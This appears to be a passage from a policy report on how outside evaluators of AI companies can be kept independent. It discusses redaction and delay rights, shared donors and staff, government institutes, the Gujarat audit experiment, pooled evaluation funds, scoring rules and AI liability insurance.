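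The right to remove "non-public information" is also very broad. Almost everything an embedded evaluator can learn that an outsider can't is non-public, so the company could remove nearly everything that makes the assessment worth doing. The Forum's letter would limit redaction to critical interests. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* likewise recommends a narrowly defined right to redact, with detailed public reports at least every three months. It also recommends that the company give a specific reason whenever it refuses access, and publish a plan for the recommendations it accepts.

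Evaluators can usually tell readers that redactions mattered, but someone has to judge whether they did. METR called this judgment subjective in its Frontier Risk Report and acknowledged that companies had removed some interesting supporting details without triggering a warning to readers.

#### Internal models, conversations and delays

In OpenAI's pilots, Transluce will get access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models, which may be more capable than anything on sale. An unredacted report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee can check whether OpenAI's redactions were reasonable and hear Transluce's complaints. Outsiders have to trust the committee, which is independent of OpenAI's management but still part of the wider organization.

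Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. This protects OpenAI from rumors, since an employee can be mistaken or hold a grudge. It also lets OpenAI keep a true but unproven statement out of the report by not confirming it. Apollo may reveal that OpenAI declined to confirm something, which should make readers a little suspicious, but not very, because OpenAI might have declined in order to protect a trade secret.

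Companies can delay findings too. One of the seven principles for outside assessors that OpenAI published in September is that the company should have time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could use, which is why security researchers often give software makers 90 days. It makes much less sense for a finding that a product performs worse than advertised, because customers keep buying it in the meantime. If the invented operator got 90 days' notice of a finding that its agent resolves 70% of emails instead of the advertised 87%, it could keep using the higher figure to sign up customers for another three months.

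### Can friends and guests be a check?

Working inside a company may also make evaluators more sympathetic to it. Chiodo described auditors who get a badge and a desk, go to Friday drinks and end up reluctant to criticize people who have become almost their friends. Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Short visits reduce this risk, but they leave less time to learn how the company's systems work. US law deals with a similar problem in accounting by making the lead partner on an audit step down after five years, though the firm can keep the client.

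METR acknowledges that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of those employees (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to step aside. He adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any power METR has over it.

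Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, also questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. The answer depends on what oversight is supposed to do. A bank supervisor can order a bank to change its practices, but METR can't order Anthropic to stop training a model. METR can, however, tell the public things that Anthropic's own staff wouldn't, as it did in November. If Anthropic then ended the arrangement, that would be visible and embarrassing, which gives METR some protection. METR would have much less protection if Anthropic instead answered its requests more slowly.

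### Shared donors and staff

On November 28, Bak-Coleman widened the criticism from METR to most of the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve members. He describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Much of the charitable money is connected with *effective altruism*, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and treats AI as a major danger.

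Page Hedley, who leads the Forum member Guidelight, previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and directed the AI program at Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled funds also support METR. Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was once a founding advisor at Transluce. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if the AI companies were BP and Shell, and their investors' charities funded the groups that checked them.

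Bak-Coleman expects defenders to answer that the donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold theirs. This answers part of the criticism, since a donor who has given shares away can't get richer from them, but the charity that holds them still has more to spend when the price rises. He replies that the structure matters more than individual intentions, and that the public has to be able to trust it. He applies METR's own "reasonable person" test to the network as a whole.

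Many reasonable people would probably trust these evaluators somewhat less if they knew about the ties, though how much less depends on the evaluator. METR refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies, and Bak-Coleman notes that some Forum members, such as the Center for Democracy & Technology, mostly fall outside this network. He maps connections but doesn't show that any of them changed a finding. He made the map with extensive help from AI and asks readers to report errors.

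Shared donors and staff make a second opinion less valuable. Suppose two evaluators each have a 20% chance of missing a serious problem. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss it only 4% of the time. If they have the same training, friends and assumptions, so that one always misses what the other misses, both will miss it 20% of the time. A company that hosts four evaluators from one small community therefore gets less of a check than it would from four unrelated evaluators.

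#### Attacks from the other side

Political critics have attacked some of the same people for their links to effective altruism. Curi reports that the critics singled out METR staff and their ties to the companies. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has since joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that he joined after the investigation ended. The timing matters because the SEC's rules also depend on which period an audit covers. Under a rule like the accountants' on job talks, a full disclosure would also include when the discussions about the board seat began.

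AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the field has always been small and that people from leading AI companies are well suited to evaluating models. Experience does help, but evaluators could still step aside when a former or prospective employer's models are being tested.

The two criticisms imply opposite biases. Evaluators whose donors fear AI might exaggerate its dangers, while evaluators with friends at AI companies might play them down. But a finding that a new model is extraordinarily capable could please both donors and developers, because it confirms the donors' fears and advertises the developer's model. Readers therefore have the most reason to be careful with impressive capability results, and less reason to worry when an evaluator reports that a model is mediocre.

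Little of this affects tests of ordinary commercial agents. A donor who worries about AI taking control has no obvious stake in whether a refunds agent resolves 70% or 87% of emails, and so is unlikely to pay anyone to find out.

### Government institutes

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that do work similar to METR's. Taxpayers fund both, so they don't need contracts from the companies they test and can't lose clients to more lenient evaluators by writing harsh reports.

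Government funding doesn't give the US and UK institutes a right to test companies' unreleased models, though. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with them as voluntary. An institute that wants to test the next unreleased model therefore has the same reason as METR to stay on good terms with the developer. Institute staff may also hope for jobs at AI companies, which can usually pay far more than a government.

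Governments also have their own interests. They want domestic companies to grow, which favors lenient results for those companies, and they may be in a political fight with a particular developer, which could favor harsh ones. They also buy AI systems themselves. In September 2026, the White House wanted the industry to find ways to police itself, according to Curi, and an official told her that the leading companies "need to come to a consensus on what they want". An institute in that government might find it awkward to report that self-policing had failed.

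Politicians can also affect what an institute finds, without anyone altering a result, by changing which problems it tests for. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and put more emphasis on crime and national security. The US dropped the word "safety" from its own institute's name that June.

The political stake can be larger than a commercial one. Suppose an institute has a budget of $50 million a year, and a harsh report on a favored company raises the chance of a 20% budget cut by 5 percentage points. The expected loss is $500,000 a year. For the hypothetical evaluator whose chance of losing a $200,000-a-year client rises by 50 percentage points, the expected loss is $100,000 a year. The officials who decide whether to publish the institute's result will probably think about the budget, even if the staff who score the test never do.

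An evaluator outside government can also take government money. The UK institute is among METR's funders, and METR has a small contract to advise the European AI Office on measuring the risk of losing control of AI. These payments make METR less reliant on private donors. They also come from two different governments, which are less likely to want the same answer than two offices of one government. But they don't help METR gain access to a company that refuses it.

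## Separating who pays from who chooses the evaluator

An evaluator has a reason to be lenient if the operator can drop it, even if some of its money comes from elsewhere. The strongest evidence on what happens when someone other than the operator chooses the evaluator comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hires and pays a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the smoke and wastewater, and reports to the state's pollution regulator. No firm may audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator can strike off auditors who file false reports. But plants were paying about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common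 type, cost about 40,000, so some auditors probably weren't taking the measurements at all.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year trial covering 473 plants. They randomly selected about half (233) for new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

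1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. Auditors got a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool instead of a fee from the plant.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. A repeat measurement like this is a *back-check*.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average was still 45,000.

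Toward the end of the trial, the colleges also back-checked plants under the old rules, whose auditors had no warning that this could happen. The study's estimates give roughly these results across all the pollutants:

| Share of readings within the legal limit | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| According to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |

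The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. The readings for particles in smoke suggest that many auditors had been making up numbers. Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants were over the limit, while back-checks showed that 59% were. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the back-check readings.

In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more violations at plants that hadn't hired them than at plants that had. So better auditors volunteering for the new scheme can't explain the improvement.

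Plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. For one common measure of water pollution, a drop of that size is larger than the legal limit, because the worst plants exceeded the limit many times over. Those plants made nearly all of the reductions, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This fits how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where the reading was less than 1.5 times the limit.

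The size of the drop in pollution is less certain than the improvement in reporting, because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimated drop shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

More government inspections didn't have a comparable effect. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a report on the same project for one of its funders, gives preliminary results from a second experiment, which doubled inspections from two to four a year. Inspectors found more violations, but pollution didn't fall significantly.

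### Which change did the work?

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant under the new rules got the whole package. The sample was too small to test each change separately. The package also nearly doubled auditors' pay per audit, which could have made them more afraid of losing the work.

There is some evidence that accuracy pay affected reporting. When it began, reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations at plants under the new rules and stayed flat at the others. But accuracy pay began at every plant under the new rules at the same time, so another change at those plants then could also explain the rise. The evidence for back-checks is weaker. Near the end of the trial, auditors reported more accurately at plants under the old rules if one of their readings at such a plant had recently been back-checked.

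Duflo and colleagues argue that each change depends on the others. A plant that can still choose its auditor will look for a lenient one, even if the fee comes from a central pool. An assigned auditor won't measure anything if the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring. Without back-checks, a plant can bribe its assigned auditor. In the earlier inequality for when leniency is profitable, assignment lowers λ (the effect of a bad report on future business) and back-checks raise q (the chance of detection).

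By this reasoning, who chooses the evaluator matters more than who pays. Learner drivers, for example, often pay for their test but can't pick the examiner. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the UK's financial regulator can require an outside expert to review a bank or other firm and can appoint the expert itself, and the firm pays either way. But if a foundation gave an operator $60,000 to spend on any evaluator it liked, the operator could still look for the most lenient one.

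The same reforms would probably cut false reports by less in AI evaluation than the 80% seen in Gujarat. All sides agreed that Gujarat's audits were unreliable before the study began, whereas AI evaluators have published results that companies disliked, so there is probably less bias to remove. Pollution readings are also easier to verify, because two laboratories can measure the same chemical with the same method, while two unbiased evaluators can disagree about whether a customer who gave no feedback was satisfied.

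The experiment also didn't test whether companies would pay into a pool, because the researchers raised the money themselves. It lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the effect might fade if the people doing back-checks began to collude with the auditors.

### How a pooled fund would work

A *pooled fund* collects money from many evaluated companies, and a separate body uses it to pay evaluators. The most detailed plan for AI is by Kalkar and colleagues, who would use such a fund to pay independent verification organizations (IVOs). It would work like this:

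1. A law makes AI companies pay an evaluation fee in advance. The fee reflects how much work the company's systems are likely to need, with a sliding scale so that small companies pay less. A publicly accountable body approves the fees and the fund's budget.
2. A fund administrator collects and holds the money. It is part of the body that decides who qualifies as an IVO, but has separate governance in which neither companies nor IVOs take part. An independent auditor checks its accounts every year.
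3. IVOs bid for each evaluation by submitting a plan that names the system version, its intended use, the question to answer, the methods and the evidence needed.
4. A committee whose members serve fixed terms rejects bids that fall short on method, expertise, staffing or security, and compares prices only among the rest. If several IVOs qualify, it rotates the work or holds a competition. The company can object only by documenting a conflict of interest or a missing qualification.
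5. The administrator pays in stages, for example when the IVO finishes collecting data, when it delivers evidence that others can inspect, and when it submits the final assessment.

Suppose the invented operator's customer-service agent went through this process and the winning bid was $60,000, split into three payments of $20,000. The IVO would get $60,000 whether it found that the agent resolved 87% of emails or 70%.

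Paying an IVO more for a pass would encourage leniency, and paying it more for failures would encourage excessive strictness. With a bonus of $100 for each failure in a test of 500 emails, an IVO would earn an extra $6,500 for reporting a success rate of 87% and an extra $15,000 for reporting 70%. The $8,500 difference would give it a reason to count every silent customer as a failure. Kalkar and colleagues therefore rule out both kinds of bonus.

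Milestone pay also has a weakness, because an IVO on a fixed price keeps more of the money if it does less work. If it noticed halfway through that the agent sometimes refunded the wrong customer, investigating properly might cost it another $10,000. Under the plan, the IVO could ask for a bigger budget, but the oversight body would have to review the change. The fund would also keep a reserve for repeat tests and incidents, which neither the companies nor the original IVO could block.

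Someone also has to check the quality of the work behind each milestone. The administrator can't easily do this, because Kalkar and colleagues want it to pay without seeing the findings, which might influence whom it hires next. They assign the checking to the oversight body, which would review a mix of random, high-stakes and disputed evaluations. An IVO whose conclusions lacked support would have to redo the analysis at its own expense, and a serious or repeated failure would stop it from getting new work. Future assignments would also depend partly on these reviews.

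The people who wrote the plan could benefit from it. All four belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, and two also belong to the evaluator Humane Intelligence. A compulsory fund would create steady demand for evaluations, and the plan sets aside grants for new evaluators and methods. This is a reason to be skeptical about how much testing they say companies need. It is less of a reason to doubt their rules for assigning the work, which would stop evaluators like them from courting clients.

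The fund might not help the furniture shop for a long time. It would start with the companies that build the most advanced models, and businesses that use other companies' models would join as the market grew. Even then, an operator's own tests could be enough for low-risk uses. For example, Kalkar and colleagues say a model may need an IVO when it screens job applicants but may not when it drafts emails. An agent that only answers questions about deliveries would probably be exempt.

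### Voluntary funds and compulsory levies

A pooled fund can be set up without a law. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that leading AI companies voluntarily pay 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into an AI Assessment Fund. Each company would pay an estimated $10 million to $50 million, similar to what large US companies pay for a financial audit. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would choose and pay the assessors and rotate them after a set period.

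Both proposals let someone other than the company choose the evaluator, but under the voluntary one a company can stop paying. If six companies each gave $30 million, losing one would cost the fund a sixth of its $180 million budget. Individual assessors wouldn't depend on any one company, but the fund would, and its managers might avoid hiring an assessor who had angered a member company.

Meta voluntarily gave some independence to its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's decisions about what users may post. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to pay for the board's first six years, and it can't end a board member's contract without the trustees' consent. Kalkar and colleagues point out that the board still relies on Meta to add money to the trust. An irrevocable payment protects evaluators only until the money runs low, so a fund would be safer if companies had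 to renew their contributions years before then.

A compulsory levy separates who pays from who chooses the evaluator, and US accounting has one. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit that regulates auditors, collects fees from public companies and brokers under the Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank Acts. The SEC oversees its budget, and companies that don't pay face legal action.

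However, the PCAOB levy pays only for supervising auditors, and companies still choose and pay their own. The PCAOB is therefore a good precedent for collecting money from thousands of companies, but not for assigning evaluators to them. Duflo and colleagues note that three former SEC chairmen testified in favor of making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't adopt even that.

The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, comes closer to a pooled fund. The US Environmental Protection Agency and carmakers finance it jointly, and separate committees evaluate its projects independently of both. But it produces research on pollution in general, while an AI evaluator's report may affect the sales of a single company that helped pay for it.

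Brundage and colleagues considered industry levies and pools run by regulators, and payment by business customers or insurers. They found so little evidence on how these work that they recommended more research instead of any one funding model.

### Who chooses and pays under current law

Legislators have done much more to define who can be an evaluator than to stop companies from choosing their own. The table covers the main US laws and bills and the EU's code for developers of general-purpose AI models.

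| Law or code | Status | Does a company have to be tested? | Choosing and paying the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Signed September 9, 2026 | No | The tested company may pay market rates, but the fee can't depend on the result |
| California AB 1405 | Signed September 2026 | Concerns auditors | Sets up a public registry of AI auditors by 2029 |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Passed May 2026 | No | The state approves up to five IVOs for a pilot |
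| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Large developers, yearly from 2028 | Auditors must be "competent" and "financially independent" of the leading AI companies |
| Federal FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced July 2026; still a bill in October | Very large developers, every six months | The IVO must have a license from the Commerce Department |
| EU Code of Practice | In use; voluntary | Developers that sign it, if they can find a qualified evaluator | The developer looks for the evaluator |

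SB 813 has the clearest rules on money. The signed text (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) gives California's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to write the criteria for becoming an independent verification organization (IVO). The agency must consider whether an applicant manages its conflicts of interest and is free of the tested company's control. But the law expressly lets an IVO take payment from the company it assesses, and it doesn't limit how much of an IVO's income can come from one company, though the agency could add a limit in the criteria.

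No company in California has to hire an IVO. BSA, a software industry association, welcomed the late amendments that made this clear and removed a planned state commission on AI standards. A company may still want an audit, because if someone sues over harm from an AI system, a court can treat the audit as relevant but not conclusive evidence. This gives the company a reason to seek a favorable audit, and the law lets it choose an evaluator it expects to provide one. The law bans fees that depend on the result, but an evaluator can still hope that a favorable audit will bring repeat business.

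AB 1405 will make auditors easier to find through an online registry, which the state must publish by January 1, 2029, according to the CalMatters summary of the bill. The registry may keep out unqualified auditors, but a company can still choose the registered auditor it expects to be most lenient.

Connecticut gives companies a stronger reason to take part, because verified companies can get what Kalkar and colleagues call "evidentiary support" in civil cases. The state's Department of Consumer Protection approves at most five independent verification organizations (IVOs). This limits companies' ability to look for a lenient IVO, but they can still choose the most lenient one approved unless the department also assigns them.

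The effect of Illinois's requirement will depend on what "financially independent" means. If it means that an auditor can take no money from the developer, somebody else will have to pay, which in practice would require a fund. If it means what it does in accounting, where auditors can earn their income from clients' fees but can't own clients' shares, developers can keep paying. Yearly audits then add to the pressure on auditors, because each report comes shortly before the next contract.

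The federal bill would double the frequency and therefore the amount of repeat business at stake. A separate discussion draft in Congress, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would protect licensed IVOs from lawsuits except over willful misconduct. That would encourage more evaluators to enter the market, but it would also reduce the legal risk for careless or lenient ones.

According to Brundage and colleagues, signing the EU code is voluntary but makes it easier for a developer to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. The exception for developers that can't find a qualified evaluator is sensible while there are few qualified evaluators, but a developer could search half-heartedly and then report that it found nobody.

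None of the US laws and bills in Kalkar and colleagues' survey, current to October 2026, pools companies' fees or assigns them evaluators. Most of the testing they mandate concerns catastrophic risks from the most advanced models, so none of them would require anyone to check a claim that a customer-service agent resolves 87% of emails.

### Cost, expertise and delay

Compulsory tests could ruin small operators. An operator with ten customers paying $1,000 a month takes in $120,000 a year, so a single $60,000 test would use up half its annual revenue. Brundage and colleagues warn that some start-ups might not launch a product if they had to go through an audit they couldn't manage.

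A levy based on revenue avoids this. In a market with ten large operators that earn $200 million a year each and 1,000 small ones that earn $120,000 each, a levy of 0.5% would cost each small operator $600 a year and raise $10.6 million in total. That would pay for 176 tests if all of it went on testing. The fund could test each large operator four times a year and still test 136 of the small ones, about one in seven. Picking them at random would give every small operator some reason to be honest. An operator that charges 99 cents per resolution could cover the levy by raising its price by half a cent.

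The large operators would pay for nearly all of this and would probably object. The best argument for making them pay is that buyers who can't tell good agents from bad ones trust the whole market less, and large operators have the most sales to lose.

Random assignment can also give a company an evaluator who doesn't understand its product. This mattered little in Gujarat, where every certified auditor measured the same pollutants in the same way. But an evaluator who is good at testing coding agents may know nothing about refunds, and may give a refund agent a low score only because they set it up badly.

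Assignment only has to be independent of what the company wants, not completely random, so a committee can list qualified evaluators and choose among them by lot. The company's right to object needs strict limits, though. Suppose five evaluators are qualified and their scores are typically 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 points too high. A random draw gives a score that is 4 points too high on average. If the company could reject the two strictest evaluators without giving a reason, the average would rise to 6 points. Even without rejections, scores would be too high on average, because random assignment doesn't correct leniency that most evaluators share.

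Delay is a more serious problem for AI than for factories. Kalkar and colleagues report that leading developers release a new model about every two months. If bidding and selection took eight weeks and testing took six, the report would often describe a version the company had already replaced. They also say an IVO's finding should apply only to the version it tested, so every important update could require repeating the process.

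Longer assignments would help with both expertise and delay. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year when getting to know a client takes a lot of work. A fund could assign an evaluator to one operator for three years, with no renewal, and let it start testing each new version immediately. The evaluator would have time to learn how the agent works, and the operator would have no next contract to offer. The evaluator would also have time to make friends at the company, so the fund could ask a different evaluator to repeat some of the tests.

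A harder objection is that there may not be enough good evaluators or methods to spend the money on. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialized nonprofits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff evaluating the safety of the most advanced AI. BSA, whose members sell software and would prefer fewer rules, called California's framework for IVOs "premature". Even Kalkar and colleagues concede that the institutions to certify evaluators and validate their methods don't exist yet. They would phase in the requirements as methods improve. Until then, a fund could at least pay for simple tests, like rerunning an operator's agent on new emails.

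### Who controls the fund

A pooled fund replaces many paying customers with one. If it became an evaluator's only source of income, the evaluator would have to please the fund's administrator instead of operators. An administrator under political pressure to make the industry look safe could give more work to lenient evaluators without asking anyone to change a score. An administrator hostile to the industry could favor harsh evaluators in the same way.

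Kalkar and colleagues try to prevent this by keeping companies and IVOs out of the fund's governance, but companies could still give technical advice on the requirements for bidders. An operator could recommend requiring two years' experience with its own software, knowing that only its previous evaluators have it. California faces a similar risk in writing its criteria for IVOs, because SB 813 requires the agency's working groups to include engineers from competing AI companies. These engineers know the technology well, but their employers would also prefer undemanding evaluators.

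Evaluators could capture the fund too. They would gain from more compulsory tests, higher prices and qualifications that keep out newcomers. Kalkar and colleagues' plan includes a separate account for new entrants, which would help somewhat with the barriers to newcomers.

Publishing every assignment, bid and score would make favoritism easier to detect. Suppose two evaluators each run 50 tests on randomly assigned agents from the same market, and one reports an average resolution rate of 80% and the other 72%. Chance could produce some of the difference, but if the more generous evaluator also kept getting more work, the administrator would have to explain why. Outsiders can't make this comparison when operators choose their own evaluators, because a high average may just mean that operators with better agents hired that evaluator.

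Assignment also doesn't stop an operator from offering its evaluator consulting work or a job. A fund would still need rules on other services and cooling-off periods, and back-checks to catch evaluators that break them.

### The plan to assign credit raters

After banks shopped for ratings in the years before the 2008 financial crisis, the US considered no longer letting them choose their rating agency. In 2008, New York's attorney general reached a deal under which rating agencies would charge upfront. An agency could then get paid even if a bank didn't like the rating, but the bank still chose the agency.

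In 2010, the Senate voted for a proposal by Senators Al Franken and Roger Wicker to have a board, made up mostly of investors' representatives, choose which credit rating agency gave each structured product its first rating. The final Dodd-Frank Act instead required the SEC to study the idea, then set up an assignment system if it judged one necessary or appropriate, using the Senate's version unless it found a better alternative. The SEC recommended a public discussion in its December 2012 report and held one in May 2013. It never set up an assignment system, and issuers still choose and pay their rating agencies.

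Nobody tried the plan, so it isn't evidence that assignment fails. But it does suggest that assignment is politically difficult to adopt, even after a disaster that cost investors huge sums. The companies that would have lost the power to choose were few and well organized, while the investors who would have gained were scattered and had less reason to lobby. AI operators and their customers are in much the same position.

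The plan also covered only the first rating, so an issuer that disliked the result could have bought a second one and advertised that. A fund for AI evaluators could easily leave the same gap. An operator with an assigned score of 70% could hire its own evaluator, get 85% and put the higher figure on its sales page. The fund should still allow second tests, because the assigned evaluator might be wrong, but it should require operators to display the assigned score beside any second score they publish.

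## Paying evaluators for being right

An evaluator on a fixed fee from a pooled fund gains nothing from a high or low score, but also loses little if the score is wrong. The alternative is to give it a stake in accuracy, as the Gujarat trial did when it tied auditors' pay to back-checks. A fund could pay AI evaluators according to how well they predict an agent's later results, or the evaluator could be an insurer, which has to pay when the agent causes a loss.

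### How a scoring rule rewards honesty

Suppose an evaluator has tested an agent and believes it will succeed on 70% of future tasks. The fund asks for that probability and later deducts a penalty from the evaluator's fee. Under the *Brier score*, the penalty for each task is the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. If the evaluator reports 70%, its penalty is 0.3² = 0.09 for a success and 0.7² = 0.49 for a failure, so it expects

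0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21

If it reports 90%, the penalty for a success falls to 0.01, but the penalty for a failure rises to 0.81:

0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25

In general, an evaluator that believes q and reports p expects a penalty of q(1 − q) + (p − q)². Its report affects only the second term, which is zero when p equals q. A rule like this, under which an honest report gives the best expected result, is called a *proper scoring rule*. Some rules that look just as sensible are not proper. For example, if the penalty were the absolute difference instead of its square, an evaluator that believes 70% would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70% and only 0.30 for reporting 100%.

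Stanford AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition*, which took entries until November 30, 2026, used the Brier score. Entrants wrote programs to predict whether an AI system had answered a question correctly, without running the system. A program that always answers 0.5 scores 0.25, the same penalty the evaluator above expects for exaggerating by 20 points. Entrants couldn't choose which AI systems to predict, and the organizers checked the predictions against answers they had never released.

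A scoring rule also gives an evaluator a reason to test agents properly. Suppose half of all agents succeed on 90% of tasks and the other half on 50%. A lazy evaluator that reports 70% for every agent gets an average penalty of 0.21, while one that measures each agent's success rate accurately gets 0.17. If the fund deducts $500,000 times the penalty, proper testing earns the evaluator an extra $20,000 per agent on average. The basic fee would have to be high, because even the careful evaluator would lose an average of $85,000 per agent in deductions.

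Paying an evaluator for accuracy doesn't cancel any stake it has in the score. Suppose the evaluator also hopes for consulting work from the operator, worth $1,000 on average for every point the evaluator adds to the score. It would earn the most by adding 10 points, which gains it $10,000 and costs it $5,000 in extra penalties. Raising the deduction to $5 million times the penalty would reduce the exaggeration to 1 point, but the basic fee would have to rise tenfold, so it is cheaper to keep the operator from offering the consulting work.

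### Who records the outcomes

A scoring rule works only if someone observes the outcomes after the evaluator has reported, and the operator can't be the only observer. Suppose the invented customer-service agent really resolves 70% of emails, but the operator counts silent customers as resolved and records 87%. Scored against that record, an evaluator that reports 70% gets an average penalty of about 0.142, and one that reports 87% gets about 0.113. The rule would pay the evaluator more for repeating the operator's exaggeration. To prevent this, the furniture shop's staff, or someone else with nothing to gain from a high count, would have to judge a random sample of conversations.

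An evaluator could also avoid penalties by being harsh, because if it reports 40% and no shop buys the agent, nobody learns whether 40% was right. The fund could prevent this by running every tested agent on some new emails, whether or not it sells. The contract would have to name the version tested, or a model update could make an accurate prediction look wrong.

### The case for compulsory insurance

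An insurer's profit works somewhat like a scoring rule. Suppose an insurer believes that a company has a 2% chance each year of causing a $10 million claim. It expects to pay $200,000 a year and charges $250,000. If the true chance is 5%, it pays $500,000 a year on average and loses $250,000. If it overestimates the risk, it may lose the customer to a rival.

The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes compulsory liability insurance as an alternative to letting developers hire independent verification organizations (IVOs). The full argument needs five premises, some of which other writers on AI insurance have set out in more detail:

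1. **Developers choose and pay their evaluators.** This is how most IVO proposals work, and it gives evaluators a financial reason to accept low standards.
2. **An insurer puts its own capital behind its assessment.** A mistake therefore costs it money.
3. **Developers are liable for the harm they cause.** Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, point out that a company that is not liable has no reason to buy cover. If a law forced it to buy some anyway, the price wouldn't track the risk.
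4. **Insurers can act on what they find.** Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, lists their tools, which include safety standards as a condition of cover, lower premiums for safer companies, audits, and refusing claims after reckless conduct.
5. **Developers can't avoid outside insurers.** A company can't lose more than it owns, so it may ignore the risk of a disaster that would bankrupt it anyway. A very large one can insure itself through a subsidiary, which is hardly an independent check. The law therefore has to require cover from someone else.

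Developers would still choose and pay their insurer, and would look for the cheapest one. That is often the insurer that has most underestimated the risk, just as the most favorable of several honest evaluations is usually too favorable. But an insurer loses money if it underestimates the risk, while an evaluator that is too generous may get another contract. The proposal therefore depends mostly on how much of the loss the insurer actually bears.

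### What insurers of AI agents do now

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) is a start-up that tests, certifies and insures AI agents. According to Fortune (2025), it launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors, including Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann. METR board member Rajiv Dattani co-founded the company. The company's standard, AIUC-1, has more than 50 requirements covering safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society.

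Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, and the auditing firms themselves describe who does what:

| Task | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Write the standard and accredit auditors | AIUC |
| Decide which agent to certify and choose the auditor | The company selling the agent |
| Review code, settings, logs and policies | An accredited auditor, such as Schellman |
| Attack the agent with thousands of prompts and retest it every quarter | AIUC |
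| Issue the certificate | AIUC |
| Sell the insurance | AIUC |

The company selling the agent buys both the certificate and the insurance. Zeltser compares this arrangement to bond ratings that issuers pay for, and cites Zack Korman's argument that it creates conflicts of interest at every step. AIUC-1 also doesn't define "AI agent", so a seller could certify a version with few tools and sell one with many.

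AIUC's founders reply that they lose money if insured agents cause losses. But Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* describes the money they stand to lose as commission. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026) reports that traditional insurers back the policies. Suppose a customer pays $500,000 a year for $50 million of cover, and AIUC keeps 20% of the premium. A claim for the full amount would cost the backing insurers $50 million, while AIUC would lose $100,000 a year if the customer's policy ended.

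AIUC would lose far more if the insurers stopped working with it. This puts it in a better position than an ordinary hired evaluator, because the insurers want accurate assessments and can end its business. Requiring AIUC to pay, say, 5% of each claim would strengthen its stake considerably. The founders' reply also covers only agents that AIUC insures. If AIUC certified an agent without insuring it, a failure would hurt AIUC's reputation but cause it no insurance loss.

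The policy AIUC arranged for the voice AI company ElevenLabs in February 2026 covers data leaks, unauthorized advice, and false statements by an agent that cause financial loss. AIUC offers up to $50 million in coverage per customer, the highest limit among the specialist insurers in CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). CSIS is a Washington think tank, and Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes IVOs, sponsored the report.

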